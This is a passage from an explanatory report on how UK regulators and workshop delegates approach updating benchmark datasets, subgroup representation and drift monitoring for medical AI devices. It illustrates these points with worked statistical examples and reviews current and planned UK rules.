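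The delegates expected a static benchmark to become less representative as a developer adds genes, patient groups and scanners. But they also noted that updating it could change the agreed baseline the regulator uses to assess performance.

Collecting new cases is slow as well. Nguyen and colleagues report that UK patients wait an average of 5.6 years for a diagnosis, and that more than a third of the 30,000 people affected have no genetic diagnosis. The 63 genes account for over 90% of diagnosed cases in Europe. The remaining 200 or so account for less than 10%, so each causes fewer than 1 in 2,000 cases on average. Finding ten patients with one of these rarer genes would typically require a pool of more than 20,000 diagnosed patients, more than the UK has.

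### Three ways to update a benchmark

The delegates agreed that benchmarks may need updating alongside the product, but they did not propose a method. They discussed version control only for the AI itself. The three methods below are possible answers to their problem, not proposals from the workshop or the MHRA. The nearest precedent is the US image collection MIDRC, which adds to its withheld test images with every batch.

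Suppose a benchmark contains 400 patients with the 36 original genes. The developer extends the AI to 63 genes and collects data from 100 patients with the new genes. The table shows how many patients each version of the AI gets right.

| AI version | Original 400 patients | 100 patients with new genes | All 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, 36 genes | 360 (90%) | 0 (0%) | 360 (72%) |
| New, 63 genes | 348 (87%) | 60 (60%) | 408 (81.6%) |

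The developer could keep the original 400 patients as a fixed core and report results for the 100 new ones separately. The new AI gets 12 fewer of the original patients right, perhaps because it has more genes to choose from when it picks its top five. The combined accuracy of 81.6% would hide this loss. The 60% accuracy on the new patients is only a rough estimate, with a margin of error of about 10 points, and 100 patients spread over 27 genes means fewer than four per gene on average. The core also keeps ageing, and once hospitals replace the scanners that produced its images, a good result on it is weak evidence of how the AI performs on current patients.

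A second method is to give each edition of the dataset a version number and quote it with every result. The new AI then scores 87% on version 1 and 81.6% on version 2, and nobody mistakes the drop from the old 90% to the new 81.6% for a decline in the AI. A record of changes might also have explained the Moscow results that are impossible with two groups of 50 women. But a regulator that had agreed to a minimum of 85% on version 1 would still have to decide whether 81.6% on version 2 was good enough.

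Running both versions of the AI on both datasets makes that decision easier. The old AI's score drops from 90% to 72% when the dataset changes, and the new AI scores 81.6% on the larger dataset. But the developer has to pay to keep the old AI working, and the comparison can lead to a lax pass mark. If the change control plan lets an update score up to 5 points below its predecessor, the minimum on the larger dataset would be 67%, or 335 patients. An update that got 60 of the new patients right would need only 275 of the original 400, so its accuracy on the original genes could fall from 90% to 69%.

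Combining the methods avoids most of these weaknesses. The developer would number both datasets, run both AIs on each, and set a separate limit for the fixed core. With a limit of 5 points for the core, the update in the table would pass despite its 3-point loss, and the regulator could judge the results for the new genes separately. The core would also measure the total change since approval. The delegates strongly agreed that a series of minor updates can add up to a significant change, even if each one is acceptable.

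### Missing patients in a skin lesion dataset

A dataset can be unrepresentative from the start. DeepX's Dermosight helps clinicians decide which skin lesions might be cancer, using images taken in a pharmacy-based service. The delegates were concerned that UK datasets contain too few images of darker skin, on which the AI might perform worse.

An overall result can hide such a weakness. Suppose a reference dataset has 200 skin cancers, only 6 of them in patients with dark skin. The AI finds 184 of the other 194 but only 3 of the 6. Its overall sensitivity is 93.5%, and would have been 95% if it had found all six. Reporting the group separately shows a sensitivity of 50%, but with so few cancers, the 95% confidence interval runs from 12% to 88%. If the true sensitivity were 80%, the developer would need about 60 cancers in patients with dark skin to estimate it to within 10 percentage points.

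According to the MHRA's account of the workshop, training an AI to work reliably in every group may take ten times as much data as the UK has. A developer could restrict the product to the groups it has tested, import data from abroad or generate synthetic images. Delegates warned that synthetic data could amplify bias, and nobody has established whether regulators would accept synthetic or foreign data for this purpose.

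Synthetic images can also make a result look more certain than it is. A generator that learned what cancer looks like on dark skin from only the six real cases could produce 600 variations on them. If the AI found half of these, the calculated confidence interval would shrink to 46–54%, although the evidence would still come from six cancers. Synthetic images may be useful for training, but the developer needs new real cases to show whether the training worked. Foreign images are real but may come from different cameras and clinics, so the developer should report them separately too.

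DeepX wanted a change control plan that would let it retrain the AI when surveillance found a gap between groups. The delegates supported this in principle, provided the intended purpose stayed the same and performance stayed within agreed limits. The MHRA adds that improving results for one group could worsen them for another. A labelled reference dataset with enough cases from each group could reveal such a decline before the update reached patients.

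### What delegates requested and what the MHRA recommended

The delegates wanted the MHRA to clarify:

- what makes a suitable benchmark dataset, how often manufacturers should run it, and whether one approach could suit every product
- how surveillance findings should affect a change control plan, and when they should override a planned update
- how a tool can expand as medical knowledge grows, and when that expansion requires a new assessment
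- which updates manufacturers must tell users about

They also wanted confirmation that a change control plan cannot cover a new intended purpose or a higher risk class. Other requests included templates, an agreed glossary and alignment with other countries' rules.

None of the 31 recommendations in the Phase 2 report mentions benchmark datasets by name. The closest is that the MHRA should develop legal provisions and guidance for change control plans, covering acceptance criteria, version control and how to revert to an earlier version. The report also recommends that manufacturers record which groups their datasets underrepresent and say how surveillance will make up for this. It recommends that they specify in advance which results would allow, pause or stop an update, and that they justify their thresholds on clinical as well as statistical grounds.

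The maker of PANProfiler Colorectal, an AI that analyses microscope slides, proposed a framework for a national reference dataset that would include difficult cases and reflect differences between laboratories. In its report, the MHRA warns that such a dataset could become outdated, or that developers could overfit to it if they also used it for development. Nobody has settled who would own or maintain it, and it might not replace testing at each hospital.

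The MHRA also considers that a benchmark for regulatory assessment must be independent of the manufacturer's development process. This is difficult for rare diseases, because the hospital with the most patients is often the one that supplied the training data. Moorfields has one of the world's largest collections for inherited retinal disease. The Eye2Gene team reserved 524 Moorfields patients for testing, but a regulator might want another organisation to hold such a test set.

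### How to judge whether a drift matters

Rotalinti and colleagues offer a way to decide how urgently to respond to a drift. They consider four characteristics:

- Velocity is how fast the change happens and in which direction. An abrupt drift might take days or weeks, and a gradual one 5 to 10 years. Even an unexpected improvement deserves investigation.
- Magnitude can be a fall in AUC, an increase in calibration error (the gap between predicted and actual risks), or the number of patients whose care would change.
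- The cause may lie in the patients, clinical practice, measurements or labels.
- Impact includes harm to patients, legal compliance, data protection, fairness between groups and the extra work for staff.

By these measures, the Scottish mammography upgrade caused an abrupt, large drift, and the main harm in live use would have been unnecessary recalls. The time scale has no category between weeks and 5 to 10 years, but failures on new CT scanners at the Mayo Clinic increased over much of a year.

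The framework has two alert thresholds, a lower one for warnings and a higher one for action. A sudden, large drift in a diagnostic or triage tool might justify suspending the tool and informing the authorities. For a small, gradual drift in a screening tool, closer monitoring and a planned recalibration may be enough. In Rotalinti and colleagues' diagram, the measured drift returns to zero after each intervention. As with any recalculated baseline, that should happen only if the intervention has solved the problem.

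Rotalinti and colleagues give no universal numbers for these thresholds, partly because magnitude has no single unit and partly because the same change can do very different amounts of harm. If an AI's sensitivity falls by 3 percentage points in breast screening, where 8 in 1,000 women have cancer, it misses one more cancer for about every 4,200 women screened. If the AI looks for bleeding in the skull and 50 in 1,000 patients have it, the same fall means one more missed case for about every 670 patients, some of whom may need treatment within hours. The thresholds may also have to change as the consequences of a drift become clearer.

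Small patient numbers also make a fall in accuracy hard to detect. The Tokyo test of Eye2Gene included 60 patients, so its accuracy of 70.4% has a margin of error of about 12 points. A clinic with that many patients could not reliably detect a 10-point fall, even if clinicians agreed that a 5-point fall required action. It would have to pool results with other clinics and adjust for their different mixes of genes.

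### Whether locked algorithms need extra monitoring

In its response to an MHRA call for evidence, the Association of British HealthTech Industries (ABHI, 2026) argues against applying one standard of surveillance to all AI. It says locked algorithms do not change by themselves, so their risks are similar to those of traditional software and "may be adequately controlled" by existing surveillance. It says algorithms that update themselves may need additional monitoring.

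ABHI has a point, because ordinary software can also fail when another system changes the data it receives, and manufacturers already have a legal duty to monitor it. But locking an algorithm doesn't protect it from drift, as the Scottish case showed. Surveillance based on incident reports might have missed that problem, because each extra recall would have looked like an ordinary false alarm.

ABHI partly accepts this. In the same response, it describes the harm from drift as indirect and says that detecting it takes performance monitoring, not just reports of individual failures. It also asks the MHRA for guidance on monitoring drift in proportion to risk. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what "existing surveillance" includes. If it includes regularly comparing live results with a baseline, it may be enough for a locked algorithm.

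A self-updating algorithm needs repeat tests on stored images far more often than a locked one, because its answers to the same images can change at any time. Both are equally exposed to new scanners and patients, so the need to monitor live data depends more on how often scanners and patients change and how much harm an error could do than on the type of algorithm.

The call for evidence drew 761 responses, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). Medical Device Network reports that 65% of respondents disagreed that current surveillance requirements are sufficient. Respondents chose to take part, so this is not a representative poll. The 65% figure also does not separate locked from self-updating AI.

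### Current UK law and the third phase

In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 apply to AI with a medical purpose. A 2024 amendment added a part on post-market surveillance, which took effect on 16 June 2025, according to iatroX's *AI Airlock, MHRA & clinicians*. Manufacturers now have stricter duties to plan surveillance, report problems and take corrective action. Northern Ireland follows EU device rules instead.

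The MHRA acknowledges that British surveillance rules assume changes in performance are distinct and detectable, and that action usually follows an incident. It remains unclear which aspects of an AI's behaviour manufacturers should monitor, how often, and which signals indicate a meaningful change. ABHI also points out that many devices enter the British market with an EU certificate, but the EU and UK have no formal system for routinely sharing surveillance data. The MHRA might therefore not learn of drift that a manufacturer reports in Germany.

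A manufacturer that significantly changes a device must notify the organisation that certified it or have the device reassessed. UK law did not formally provide for change control plans during Phase 2. A draft of the Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations 2026 would introduce them, but only for products that need outside certification, which excludes the lowest-risk devices and most laboratory tests.

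On 6 October 2026, the government accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare. MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) promises draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices by December 2026 and a timetable for all the reforms by spring 2027. The government will also explore staged authorisation, in which hospitals could use a promising AI earlier under close supervision while collecting more evidence. Those early results could also serve as a local baseline, once staff had checked the AI's accuracy.

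The third phase of the Airlock opened for applications on the same day, with three years of funding. It will examine how to monitor AI devices after release and manage them throughout their working lives. The MHRA planned to select the first participants in November 2026. Besides manufacturers, academics and others who want to test a solution can apply, so a research group without its own product could propose a way to update benchmarks.
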